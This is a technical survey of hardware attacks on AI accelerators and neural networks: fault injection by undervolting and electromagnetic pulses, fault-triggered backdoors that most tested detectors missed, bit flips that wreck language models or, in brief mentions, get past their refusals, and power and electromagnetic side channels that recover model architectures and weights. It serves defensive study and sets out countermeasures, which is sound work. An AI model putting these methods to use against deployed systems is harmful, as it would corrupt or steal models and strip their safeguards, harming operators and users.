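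Attacks on GPUs followed a few years later, including *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli, 2021). *Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) attacked image classifiers on three consumer NVIDIA cards. It assumed a cloud in which the hypervisor cannot read a customer's memory but still controls the GPU's driver. The attack set a safe voltage and frequency, waited for a chosen point in the computation, briefly switched to an unsafe combination and then restored the safe values. Each value in the unsafe combination could be within its permitted range, because the hardware did not check whether the two were safe together.

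Faults injected at random moments reduced the accuracy of four classifiers by only about 2% to 7% on one of the cards. Qiu and colleagues then searched for the computations that most affected the answer and for settings that would disturb them, which raised the average reduction to 64.5%. They also tried to make a small digit classifier give particular wrong answers, and succeeded 67.9% of the time. The search used the model's gradients, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model or a close substitute.

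At least one commonly used graphics card, the RTX 3090, still accepts low voltages from software. Omidi and colleagues lowered its voltage with a widely available tuning program and repeated a multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of each number that holds its fine detail, and a trained model's accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with the 2021 results, because the card stayed at the lowest voltage at which it ran reliably, while an attacker would briefly lower the voltage further at chosen moments. Omidi and colleagues chose that voltage because they wanted to know whether small errors during training could make models more robust.

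Much less is known about data-centre accelerators. There appears to be no public account of which voltage controls NVIDIA or other vendors lock on them, or of whether the hardware rejects unsafe combinations. An ordinary co-tenant should not have access to these controls, because changing them usually requires administrator rights. A data-centre insider has those rights, and so does anyone who has taken over the host. The attack therefore matters most under confidential computing, which is supposed to protect customers from these people.

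### Single pulses on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (May 2026) is the most systematic study of a commercial AI accelerator under electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI). Kučerák, Breier and Hou tested a USB stick that runs vision models on Intel's Myriad X chip. They removed the casing, mounted a coil on a positioning stage adapted from a 3D printer and ran the image classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11.

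The team first ran about 16,000 exploratory trials, in which a search program looked for coil positions and pulse strengths that caused errors. They did not calculate fault rates from these trials because the search favoured those settings. For the main test, they fixed the coil over one sensitive spot and ran 256 trials for each combination of network and timing, 1,536 in total. Each trial consisted of one pulse and 512 images. Half of the pulses came one second after the network started work, and the other half came one second before, while the loaded model was idle.

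| Network and timing | Accuracy within 1 point of normal | Accuracy changed by 1 to 50 points | Accuracy collapsed until reload | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

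The collapses are the most worrying result. They occurred in 18% to 31% of trials and cut accuracy from 71–78% to below 5%. The stick kept returning answers without reporting an error, and every later answer came from the damaged model until the team reloaded it. Reloading restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulses had not permanently damaged the chip. Device failures are easy to notice, and turning the USB power off and on fixed them.

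Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output of ResNet-50 after 22 of these collapses. In 12 cases, some outputs had reached the largest value the chip can represent, and the network gave every image the same label. In the other 10, the outputs looked numerically normal, so a check for extreme numbers would have missed the fault. The network mostly assigned labels from a smaller set, and its labels matched the undamaged model's on only about 23% of images. The team could not tell whether the pulse had changed the weights, the chip's instructions or its configuration, because Intel provides no way to read them back.

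Sensitivity depended heavily on position. Wrong answers clustered in two areas, one on either side of the chip, while pulses in the middle mostly caused failures. The team suggests that the control and communication circuits are in the middle, with arithmetic and memory on either side, but Intel has not published the layout. When the chip was idle, far fewer places were sensitive, and a scan of 2,750 random positions produced only three collapses. The rates in the table are for a spot chosen for its sensitivity, so a pulse at a random position would rarely do as much.

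The three networks also failed in different ways. The ResNets usually either worked normally or collapsed, whereas VGG-11 often lost only part of its accuracy. Kučerák and colleagues think its large final layers may absorb some errors. VGG-11 also had about twice as many device failures as the ResNets while running but the fewest while idle, and the team has not confirmed why. Their timing was accurate only to within milliseconds, which was too coarse to link a fault to a particular layer.

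These results come from a single stick, and another might have different sensitive spots. A repeat on another day, at a different setting, gave almost identical counts, so chance variation between sessions is unlikely to explain the results. But the team did not run an equally long test without pulses.

*From Glitches to Leaks*, an April 2026 conference talk, described tests of similar faults on another commercial neural processor. The faults made an object detection model report objects that were not there and miss real ones, with high confidence, while the device otherwise ran normally. The published summary supports the general finding but gives no success rates.

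### Faults that trigger a hidden behaviour

If an attacker can also tamper with the model before it reaches the device, the fault itself does not need to do much damage. Hommes and colleagues showed this in July 2026 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, such as a coloured square in a picture, but theirs was an unusual value inside the network that only a hardware fault would produce.

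The attacker first studies an identical board to learn which value a fault reliably creates. The attacker then trains the model, or edits its weights, to choose a particular label whenever that value appears. The model works normally until someone causes the fault on the victim's device.

The team tested small image classifiers on a common Arm microcontroller. Electromagnetic pulses produced the intended value in about 6% to 34% of attempts, depending on the target, and voltage glitches did so in 32% to 100%. Once the value appeared, the backdoor worked every time. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists much lower success rates, 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches and about 2% for electromagnetic pulses, taken from single examples on other chips. The gap suggests that success depends as much on the target and preparation as on the method.

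Hommes and colleagues also ran four well-known backdoor detectors on the models. On the digit classifier, all four found a backdoor triggered by a changed input pixel, but only one found a backdoor triggered in the second layer. On a colour-image classifier, none found the second-layer backdoor. Three of the four detectors look for triggers in the input, which the second-layer backdoor leaves unchanged.

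The attack requires access to the model's supply chain and later to the device. In the experiments, the test board sent a signal when the targeted operation began, whereas a real attacker would have to work out the timing from the device's power use or emissions. Hitting a chosen value would probably be much harder in a highly parallel GPU than in the microcontroller, which runs its instructions one after another.

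### A robot that stays faulty until someone reloads its model

FATCAT, published in November 2026, shows the effects of a lasting fault in a model that controls a machine. Horvath and colleagues used a Jetson Orin Nano to run a small model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a six-joint robot arm. They sent one magnetic pulse at the device while it was copying part of the model into memory at start-up.

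They did this for 163 model loads. In 1.2% of them, the load or the first run of the model crashed. Another 17% ended with corrupted weights, and the effects lasted until someone reloaded the model. The team then compared the movements planned by each corrupted model with those planned by the intact one. In 59% of the corrupted loads, the output contained invalid numbers, which the robot's software can detect. In 33%, the output contained valid numbers that described wild movements, with at least one joint 106 to 192 degrees away from its proper position. In the rest, the planned movements changed by less than 6 degrees.

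By these figures, about nine of the 163 loads left the robot liable to move dangerously without triggering the software's check. That is a small share, but an attacker who had time alone with the device could restart it and try again. Pulses during normal operation had briefer effects. In the worst cases, the arm swung across most of its range in under a second, and once it lunged towards a hand. It then recovered within about two seconds as the model produced new plans.

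The Jetson encrypts its memory, so someone who taps the memory connection cannot read the weights. But the device stores no check value for detecting changes to the encrypted data. It encrypts in blocks of 16 bytes, each holding eight of the robot model's weights. If a pulse alters even one encrypted bit, the device decrypts the whole block as usual and uses the resulting 16 random bytes as weights. In two of the faults that made the arm move erratically, the affected weights had all been below 0.05 in size, and some of the replacements were in the thousands or tens of thousands.

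Encryption therefore made each error larger, but it also took away the attacker's control over the new values. An integrity check would store a short code with each block and reject the block if the two no longer matched. This would make silent errors visible but require extra memory and time. Horvath and colleagues leave open whether unencrypted devices are easier or harder to attack, since a pulse would change fewer bits in them and produce fewer extreme values.

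The same paper reports that physical faults can also weaken a language model's trained refusals.

### How much of this applies to data centres

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applied a voltage glitch, clock glitch, magnetic pulse or laser directly to a data-centre AI card. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, all on microcontrollers, FPGAs or the Neural Compute Stick. The closest evidence comes from the consumer GPUs attacked through software, and from FATCAT's tests on a Jetson AGX Thor, whose GPU is from the same Blackwell generation as some NVIDIA data-centre chips.

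The Thor result doesn't transfer directly to data-centre accelerators. The pulses disturbed LPDDR memory and the circuits that connect it to the processor, whereas data-centre accelerators mostly use HBM inside the processor's package. These accelerators also have ECC, although Horvath and colleagues warn that a pulse can flip several neighbouring bits at once, more than ordinary ECC can handle. The team had to remove the Thor's cooling enclosure, after which the device easily overheated under realistic workloads, and a data-centre card produces far more heat. An insider would have to do similar work on a running server without anyone noticing. These differences suggest that the attack would be harder on data-centre cards, but nobody has shown that the cards resist it.

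### Hardware countermeasures and their limits

Glitch sensors are intended to detect a disturbance before the chip uses the wrong result. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) describes two designs originally meant to save power. In one, called Razor, an extra latch on a vulnerable path captures the signal again slightly later. If the two values differ, the signal was late and the chip can correct the error. The other design uses monitors that warn when the chip is close to its timing limit.

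Both designs suit voltage and clock glitches, which affect a large part of the chip. A magnetic pulse can disturb a small area with no sensor in it, and a laser can change a stored bit without delaying any signal. Designers can add sensors for magnetic fields or light, but each one protects only the area around it. Horvath and colleagues suggest that a device should reset itself or erase its secrets when it detects a pulse, but an attacker could then shut it down at will by triggering the detector.

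The obvious remedy for attacks through power controls is hardware that blocks unsafe combinations of voltage and frequency, whatever the driver requests. This would remove the vulnerability that Qiu and colleagues exploited, but it would not stop someone who manipulates the power supply from outside.

Shielding weakens a magnetic pulse before it reaches the chip or its memory connections. It helps most against a brief attack by someone who cannot open the device. Someone who has an edge device can remove a metal cover, as the researchers removed casings and heatsinks. Shielding inside the chip package would be harder to remove, but only the manufacturer can add it.

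Redundancy means doing the same work twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues protected the operation that copies an image into the network by running it twice with different random numbers mixed in, then checking the stored result. In 500 attempts with magnetic pulses, the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and no fault got past it. Two faults that produced the same wrong value could still pass, and protecting a whole network this way would add a lot of overhead. Running a model twice on one device also doesn't help if its stored weights are already corrupt, because both runs can give the same wrong answer. Kučerák and colleagues instead suggest using separate accelerators. Comparing the results from two can reveal a disagreement, and with three, a majority vote can override a faulty one.

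Random delays make it harder to hit a chosen operation. Execution time on the Jetson devices already varied from run to run, which made the attacks less accurate but did not stop them. An attacker can keep trying until a pulse arrives at the right moment. Delays help even less against faults in stored weights, since the pulses that damaged the idle Neural Compute Stick did not have to coincide with any computation. Because weights can be corrupted after a model loads, verifying it only at loading is not enough, and a device would have to repeat checks such as weight checksums while the model is in use.

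## What a hardware fault does to a neural network, and how it is detected

Rowhammer and physical disturbances both corrupt the numbers a network computes with. The harm depends on which bit flipped, how the chip interprets that bit, and how many later calculations use the corrupted number.

### One flip in a weight of 0.5

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and subtracts 15 from the stored exponent to get a power of two. A weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, is therefore stored with the exponent 01110, which is 14. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

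BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, has eight exponent bits and subtracts 127 from the stored value, so it stores 0.5 with an exponent of 126. Flipping the top exponent bit raises this to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. For a weight of 1.5, the same flip sets every exponent bit to 1. Both formats reserve that pattern for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation.

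INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the chip multiplies by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.78. This is a change of 128 quantisation steps, the largest that one flip can cause. The size of a step depends on the scale, so the same flip can change a weight by different amounts in two models, as *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) points out.

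| Format | Top exponent bit flipped | Sign bit flipped | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 32,768 | −0.5 | 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | −0.5 | 0.5039 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | No exponent | −0.78 | 0.51 |

Most bit flips have mild effects. Only one of the 16 possible single-bit flips of an FP16 weight of 0.5 moves it outside the range from −1 to 1. GPUHammer had to flip one of the high exponent bits to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

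### From the weight to the output

The chip multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the product to a sum of hundreds or thousands of others. If the activation is zero, a weight corrupted by a fault has no effect on that sum. Rounding can remove a small error, and many networks set negative values to zero between layers, which can remove a larger one. An error that reaches the last layer changes the answer only if it changes which word or label the model picks.

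Normalisation can limit an error or spread it. Language models repeatedly divide a token's activations by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. Suppose a token has 4,096 activations of about 1 each, and a fault turns one of them into 32,768. The divisor rises from 1 to about 512. The faulty activation shrinks to 64, but all the others shrink to about 0.002, so almost all the other information about the token is lost. A small error barely changes the divisor, so it has little effect on the other activations.

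Some stored numbers affect far more calculations than an ordinary weight does. In the models *Rotated Robustness* (2026) examines, all the INT8 weights that feed one output share a 32-bit scale, so one corrupted scale changes all of them. The network adds a bias to every output of a channel, whatever the input, so a corrupted bias shifts all of those outputs. Quantised models usually keep biases and normalisation weights at high precision because they take up little memory.

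In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier. A flip in the high-precision numbers typically changed 54% of the activations by more than a tenth and lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A flip in the 8-bit weights typically changed 1% of the activations and did not lower accuracy.

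Mixture-of-experts models have another weak point, the router, which scores the model's many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. A small change in one score can therefore replace one expert's output with another's. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, found experts that were unusually active when a model was about to end its answer, then simulated bit flips that made the router avoid them. In Mixtral, six flips tripled the length of the answers on a news classification test, while accuracy stayed at 84%. With 111 flips, the answers grew about 26 times longer and accuracy fell to 80%. Longer answers would cost more for customers who pay by the token.

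The attack was more obvious on a DeepSeek model, where the larger set of flips often produced gibberish. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off in software. The team did not flip any bits in real hardware.

A fault in the KV cache affects fewer users than a fault in a weight, but it can distort the rest of a conversation. The cache stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token, and a fault that makes a key very large can cause the model to attend almost entirely to that key's token. The error normally disappears when the server discards the cache, but it can reach other conversations if the server reuses a cached opening, such as a shared system prompt.

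### Random flips and chosen flips

Random faults usually miss the sensitive bits because they are so few. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 bits chosen at random from all the stored bits of ten quantised models. Typical accuracy hardly changed on five of the six smaller image and speech networks. The four language models fell to chance (the score from always giving the most common answer) in at most 12.5% of runs.

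The team then flipped bits only in the high-precision numbers, which hold less than 0.04% of the language models' bits. The language models fell to chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs, and the smaller networks did so within 32 flips in at least 89.8%.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can be more selective. Training already calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how fast the loss (the model's error on some test data) changes as that weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change that a flip would cause gives an estimate of the damage:

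**change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight**

If a weight has a gradient of 0.01 and a flip moves it by 1, the flip's estimated effect is 0.01. If a weight has a gradient of 0.5 and a flip moves it by 0.001, the estimated effect is 0.0005, so the search ranks the first flip higher. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the search also tries the best candidates on the model itself. *Invisible Hands* (2025) outlines the usual order, which is to find candidates within each layer and then compare the layers.

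The 2019 bit-flip attack introduced this kind of search for quantised networks. It picked the most damaging flip, applied it to a copy of the model and searched again. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it needed 28 flips on average. DeepHammer (2020) carried out the attack with Rowhammer and searched only bits that the attacker could flip in the victim's memory.

For large language models, the number of flips needed has dropped to one. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) ranked flips by the same product but considered only those that left the weight within its layer's normal range. The search skipped weights that could not reach the top of the ranking, so for a 14-billion-parameter model it calculated 15,569 scores instead of 14.8 billion. It took about 18 minutes on one A100.

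The experiments covered seven models on two tasks. In BF16, one simulated bit flip pushed accuracy below chance in every case, usually to zero. When only the INT8 weights could be altered, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. Guessing on a four-choice test would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests these models had stopped giving usable answers. The accuracy figures are the best of three runs on only 100 questions each, but the drops are too large for sampling error to explain.

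Guo and colleagues found 74 bits in a 1.8-billion-parameter language model that could each ruin it if flipped. An earlier study they cite had made language models seem robust, because the same model still had 94% accuracy on a sentiment test after 500 sign flips. That study missed the 74 bits because it considered only sign bits.

Other attacks are designed to keep the model working. According to *TFL* (2026), an attack called PrisonBreak used fewer than 25 bit flips to get past a language model's refusals. *SilentStriker* (2025) searches for flips that make answers wrong while keeping the language fluent.

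Almost all of these searches assume that the attacker knows the weights, which is realistic for openly published models but not for secret ones. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues requires knowing only the architecture. They used Rowhammer on a desktop computer whose processor ran the models from ordinary memory. In the typical run, the accuracy of all four language models fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Nobody has shown the same attack on an accelerator, and it would not work against a chip that keeps these small high-precision numbers in on-chip memory.

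### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What happens | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The answer stays the same | Only by checking stored data or intermediate values |
| Crash | The program or device stops | Immediately |
| Invalid number | Infinity or NaN appears in the results | A simple software check |
| Visibly wrong | The model repeats itself, writes gibberish or gives every input the same label | A user or an output monitor |
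| Plausibly wrong | The answer looks normal but is incorrect | Comparison with a trusted result |

Hardware faults rarely produce invalid numbers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated manufacturing and wear defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. About 28,000 simulations ended in a hang or a detected error, and about 25,000 finished with wrong results and no warning. Of the 600 million wrong values in those results, 51% were zero, 48% were other ordinary numbers and 1% were infinity or NaN.

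The share of zeros may be lower in practice. The test programs started with memory full of zeros, and many faults stopped the chip from writing a result, which left a zero in place. In a running model, the same fault could leave an old activation instead, which would look more plausible.

Neutron-beam tests measure how often such errors matter. Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, in *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, exposed GPUs running vision models to neutrons and counted an error as critical only if it changed the model's classification or detection. On an Ampere workstation card with ECC off, 8% to 37% of the silent errors were critical. Turning ECC on reduced the rate of silent errors by 60% to 80% but raised the crash rate by 50% to 140%. ECC therefore turns some silent errors into visible ones, usually a good trade-off for a data centre but less so for a vehicle.

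A wrong but plausible result is especially dangerous when a machine acts on it. The corrupted robot models, for example, produced wild movements that passed the software's check.

### Accidental corruption in large fleets

When hardware produces a wrong result without an error message, operators call it silent data corruption. The usual causes are manufacturing defects, ageing and operation close to the timing limit. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices in fleets with accelerators. Engineers had reduced the rate of random bit flips from sources such as cosmic rays to one per million.

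The best figures from training come from Meta and Google. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption while training Llama 3 for 54 days on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. That is roughly one interruption per 400 years of GPU operation, and Tung and colleagues put the six at 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions. Google reported such events every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures count only the corruption that someone noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

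Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the matrix multiplications of small language models during training in BF16. Bit flips in the sign and mantissa had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN, and flips in the next two raised the loss. Errors were most harmful in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they combine their gradients, so a single faulty GPU can corrupt every copy of the model.

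An attack can easily look like a failing chip. In both cases one machine gives wrong answers or crashes now and then, and the logs may show nothing. Because defective chips are common in a large fleet, an operator will reasonably suspect one first. The operator will normally restart the job, reload the model and replace the card, which erases the corrupted memory an investigator would need.

The pattern and timing of the errors could separate the two. Tung and colleagues found that a defective circuit often corrupts results at regular intervals, such as every 8th or 16th value, and that fewer than 40% of the wrong but ordinary numbers differed from the correct value by a single bit. One changed bit in a stored weight, with no such pattern, suggests a memory fault instead. A naturally weak cell could still be the cause, so the operator would also want to know whether the errors began when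 a particular co-tenant arrived.

Testing the hardware takes time. Meta (2022) ran long tests on machines that were out of service, and these took six months to find the corruption. Short tests on working servers found about 70% of it within 15 days, but only the longer tests found the other 30%. These figures are for CPUs. A chip that passes every test may still have produced bad results during an attack, since hammering does not necessarily damage the hardware.

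### Range checks

The defence that needs the least computation is to look for impossible values. Software can check the results for infinity and NaN, or limit each activation to the range the layer produced during testing. This takes one or two comparisons per activation, so it should add little overhead to the matrix multiplications, although this is estimated from the amount of work, not measured.

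Limiting values works well against accidental faults. In the neutron tests, it reduced the share of silent errors that were critical in an object detector from 61% to 14%. Gnad and colleagues saw no critical errors in one of the vision transformers they protected this way, but they recorded so few errors that the true share could be as high as 31%.

Range limits work badly against the attack on high-precision numbers. When Abumandour and colleagues added them to six INT8 networks, the attack succeeded exactly as often as before. INT8 arithmetic already limits each activation to a similar range, and a corrupted bias holds its channel at the edge of that range for every input. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate from 89.8% to 66.5% on one network but left it above 96% on the other five. Checking only for invalid numbers would have missed 99% of the wrong values in the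 simulations by Tung and colleagues.

### Hashes of stored weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. The operator records the hash of the correct weights, then periodically recalculates it from the weights in memory and reloads the model if the hashes differ.

Checking a model's weights with a hash takes at least as long as reading them from memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, which a Rubin GPU could read in about 6 milliseconds at its full 22 TB a second. Checking once a minute would use about 0.01% of the available memory time, plus the computation for the hash. Generating one token for one user requires roughly the same amount of reading as a check, so checking before every token would at least double the memory traffic. Actual overheads depend on the hash function and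 the hardware.

To save time, some defences check only part of the model. HASHTAG hashes the layers that a gradient-guided search would probably choose, and RADAR protects the top bits of INT8 weights. Both can miss changes made by an attacker who chooses targets differently. Models have so few biases and normalisation weights that checking them too would add almost no overhead.

Even a complete hash covers only stored weights. It misses errors in arithmetic, activations and the KV cache, as well as any flip that does its damage between two checks. It also misses changes to the program, such as the altered matrix library in GPUBreach. If the weights were already corrupt when the operator recorded the hash, every later check will pass, so the reference hash has to come from a trusted copy of the file.

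### Checksums carried through a matrix multiplication

A different kind of check can detect errors in the arithmetic itself. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. With **1** standing for a column of ones, the identity is:

**C1 = (AB)1 = A(B1)**

The same reasoning applies to the columns, where **1ᵀ**C = (**1ᵀ**A)B. The chip can calculate the right-hand sides separately and compare them with the sums of the actual result. Take these two matrices:

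| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B, row 2 | 7 | 8 |

The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The row sums of B are 11 and 15, so the rows of C should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, so the columns of C should add up to 62 and 72. All four sums match.

Suppose one flipped bit turns the 50 into 58. The second row then adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column meet, and both sums are too high by 8, so the chip can subtract 8 from that entry and continue.

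The method misses a weight that was wrong before the multiplication if the chip also uses that weight to calculate the checksums. If the 8 in B has become 9, C will have the rows (19, 24) and (43, 54), and both checks will still pass because C is the correct product of the wrong matrix. Saving the row sums of B when the model loads solves this. The saved sums still give expected totals of 41 and 93, but the rows of C now add up to 43 and 97.

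Rounding also limits the check, because floating-point sums vary slightly with the order of the additions. The check has to allow a small difference, so it misses errors below that size. The identity does not hold for non-linear steps such as normalisation, which need other protection.

In the neutron tests, checksums corrected about 60% of silent errors in the object detector. However, Gnad and colleagues cite an overhead of more than 60% for large networks, mostly from extra memory accesses. Altenbernd and colleagues also describe a study of language-model training on defective production servers, where matrix checksums mostly failed to detect the corruption, probably because the faults lay outside the matrix units.

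### Repeated computation

Redundant runs can detect errors anywhere in the calculation, including the non-linear steps, and they also help against physical faults. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error takes twice the normal computation, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times. The runs have to be deterministic, or harmless differences in rounding will look like faults. Each run needs its own accelerator and a separately loaded copy of the model.

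Operators can save money by repeating only suspicious work. Altenbernd and colleagues looked for signs of a harmful update during training and repeated the latest step when they found one, which limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating a step works only if the fault is intermittent. The reference page *Silent data corruption* describes how Google made Gemini's training deterministic so that engineers could replay a suspect step and compare the results.

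A smaller model can also check the main one. DeepDyve runs both and repeats the main model's calculation whenever they disagree. Abumandour and colleagues tested it with a checker half the size of the main model and flipped 20 bits in each. The system flagged more than 96% of inputs, so an operator would have known something was wrong. But repeating the calculation did not restore the correct answers, because the main model's weights were still corrupt.

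## Reading models from power use and electromagnetic emissions

In power and electromagnetic analysis, an attacker records the current a chip draws or the fields it emits, and works out from the recordings what the chip was computing. Unlike the attacks described so far, which make an accelerator produce wrong results, this analysis doesn't alter the computation. The measurements usually require a probe or antenna near the chip, although some accelerators also report their power use to software.

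### Why power use depends on data

Logic gates in a digital chip draw most of their current when their outputs change, because the wire attached to each output acts as a tiny capacitor that has to charge or discharge. Suppose a four-bit register holds 5, which is 0101 in binary. Overwriting it with 6 (0110) changes two bits, while overwriting it with 10 (1010) changes all four and takes roughly twice as much energy. The number of bits that change is the Hamming distance. If the register held zero beforehand, this equals the number of 1s in the new value, which is the Hamming weight.

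Changing currents also produce changing magnetic fields. A measurement on the supply line reflects the activity of the whole chip, whereas a small coil just above the chip picks up mainly the circuits beneath it. An antenna farther away can pick up radio waves from sources such as the chip's clock. The strength of these waves varies with the chip's activity, much as the strength of an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries.

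A trace is a recording of the accelerator's power use or electromagnetic emissions during one run. Its overall shape can reveal a model's architecture. Individual weights cause only tiny differences, which an attacker has to extract statistically from many traces.

### Recovering the architecture

Layers differ in how long they take and how heavily they use memory and arithmetic units, so they form visible sections in a trace. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) recorded a trace of a small Llama model generating one token on a Raspberry Pi. The trace showed the model's 16 transformer blocks in sequence, followed by the step that scores possible next tokens.

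*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) pioneered this approach, using power and electromagnetic traces to recover the architecture of neural networks on an Arm microcontroller. The attack did not need the training data and could use random inputs, as long as the attackers knew them. The microcontroller did little in parallel, so the steps were much easier to separate than on an accelerator.

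Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *TPUXtract*, used electromagnetic emissions from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator, to recover the settings of every layer of a model with 99.91% accuracy. These settings included each layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function. Earlier attacks compared the victim's traces with those of known models and failed when the victim's model was new. *TPUXtract* builds its reference traces during the attack, so it also works on new models. The attack recovers no weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy, although AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes the result as stealing a model.

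*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovered model architectures from up to 6 metres away, and also through walls. The team tested five high-end consumer GPUs in a total of 141,000 runs. Their system identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy.

The signal came largely from memory traffic. Parts such as the memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves. Each kind of layer reads and writes the card's memory in a characteristic pattern, which changes the strength of those waves. Manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to spread the emissions over a wider band and reduce interference, but the researchers could still detect them.

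Interpreting such a noisy signal required a neural network trained on many labelled examples. Xiao and colleagues trained it first on logs of GPU memory activity, which are quick to collect, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. The attack worked even when the attacker didn't know which GPU the victim had, though it worked best when they did. An attacker can recover at least a model's architecture from farther away than attacks with near-field probes would suggest.

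### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Researchers recover weights with correlation power analysis, a method developed for extracting encryption keys. The attacker chooses a step that combines a known input with an unknown weight and records traces for many different inputs. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the results and predicts how much power each would use, usually by counting bits. The predictions for the correct weight should correlate most strongly with the measurements.

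In this invented example, the secret weight is 5, and the attacker predicts power from the number of 1s in the product of the input and the guessed weight.

| Input | Measured power | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 | Prediction for weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation | | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

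Weight guesses of 5 and 10 would score equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are 1s. Attackers can avoid this problem by predicting the running sum to which the chip adds each product, because doubling the weight changes that sum less regularly.

On a real accelerator, parallel activity weakens the correlation even for the correct guess. The standard estimate of the number of traces needed, n, is:

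**n ≈ 3 + 8(z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²**

Here ρ is the correlation that the correct guess would give with unlimited traces, and z reflects how certain the attacker wants to be. The formula uses Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), which converts a measured correlation into a number with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n−3). If a wrong guess has a true correlation of zero, the difference between the transformed correlations of the right and wrong guesses has a standard deviation of √(2/(n−3)). Requiring the expected difference to be z standard deviations gives the formula.

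With z = 3.72, the correct guess ranks above any particular wrong one about 99.99% of the time. The attacker then needs about 2,750 traces at a correlation of ρ = 0.1 and about 277,000 at ρ = 0.01. For weak correlations, the number of traces n is roughly 28/ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples n.

This estimate is slightly optimistic for neural networks. An 8-bit weight has 255 wrong values, and each has a small chance of showing a higher correlation than the correct one. Some wrong guesses also have a true correlation above zero, because similar weights give similar products.

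### From Jetson GPUs to a language model

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) used correlation analysis to recover the weights of convolutional layers, which are common in image models, from the GPUs in NVIDIA's Jetson edge computers. It needed millions of traces. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, but BarraCUDA predicted the power use of only one thread, so the other 31 added noise. It also targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores, while large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores.

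*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on a Jetson Orin Nano. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs and writes the results to registers at about the same time. The team predicted the combined bit changes for all 16 results, which turned much of the earlier noise into signal. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. The paper gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of traces, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.010 and 0.017 in the formula above.

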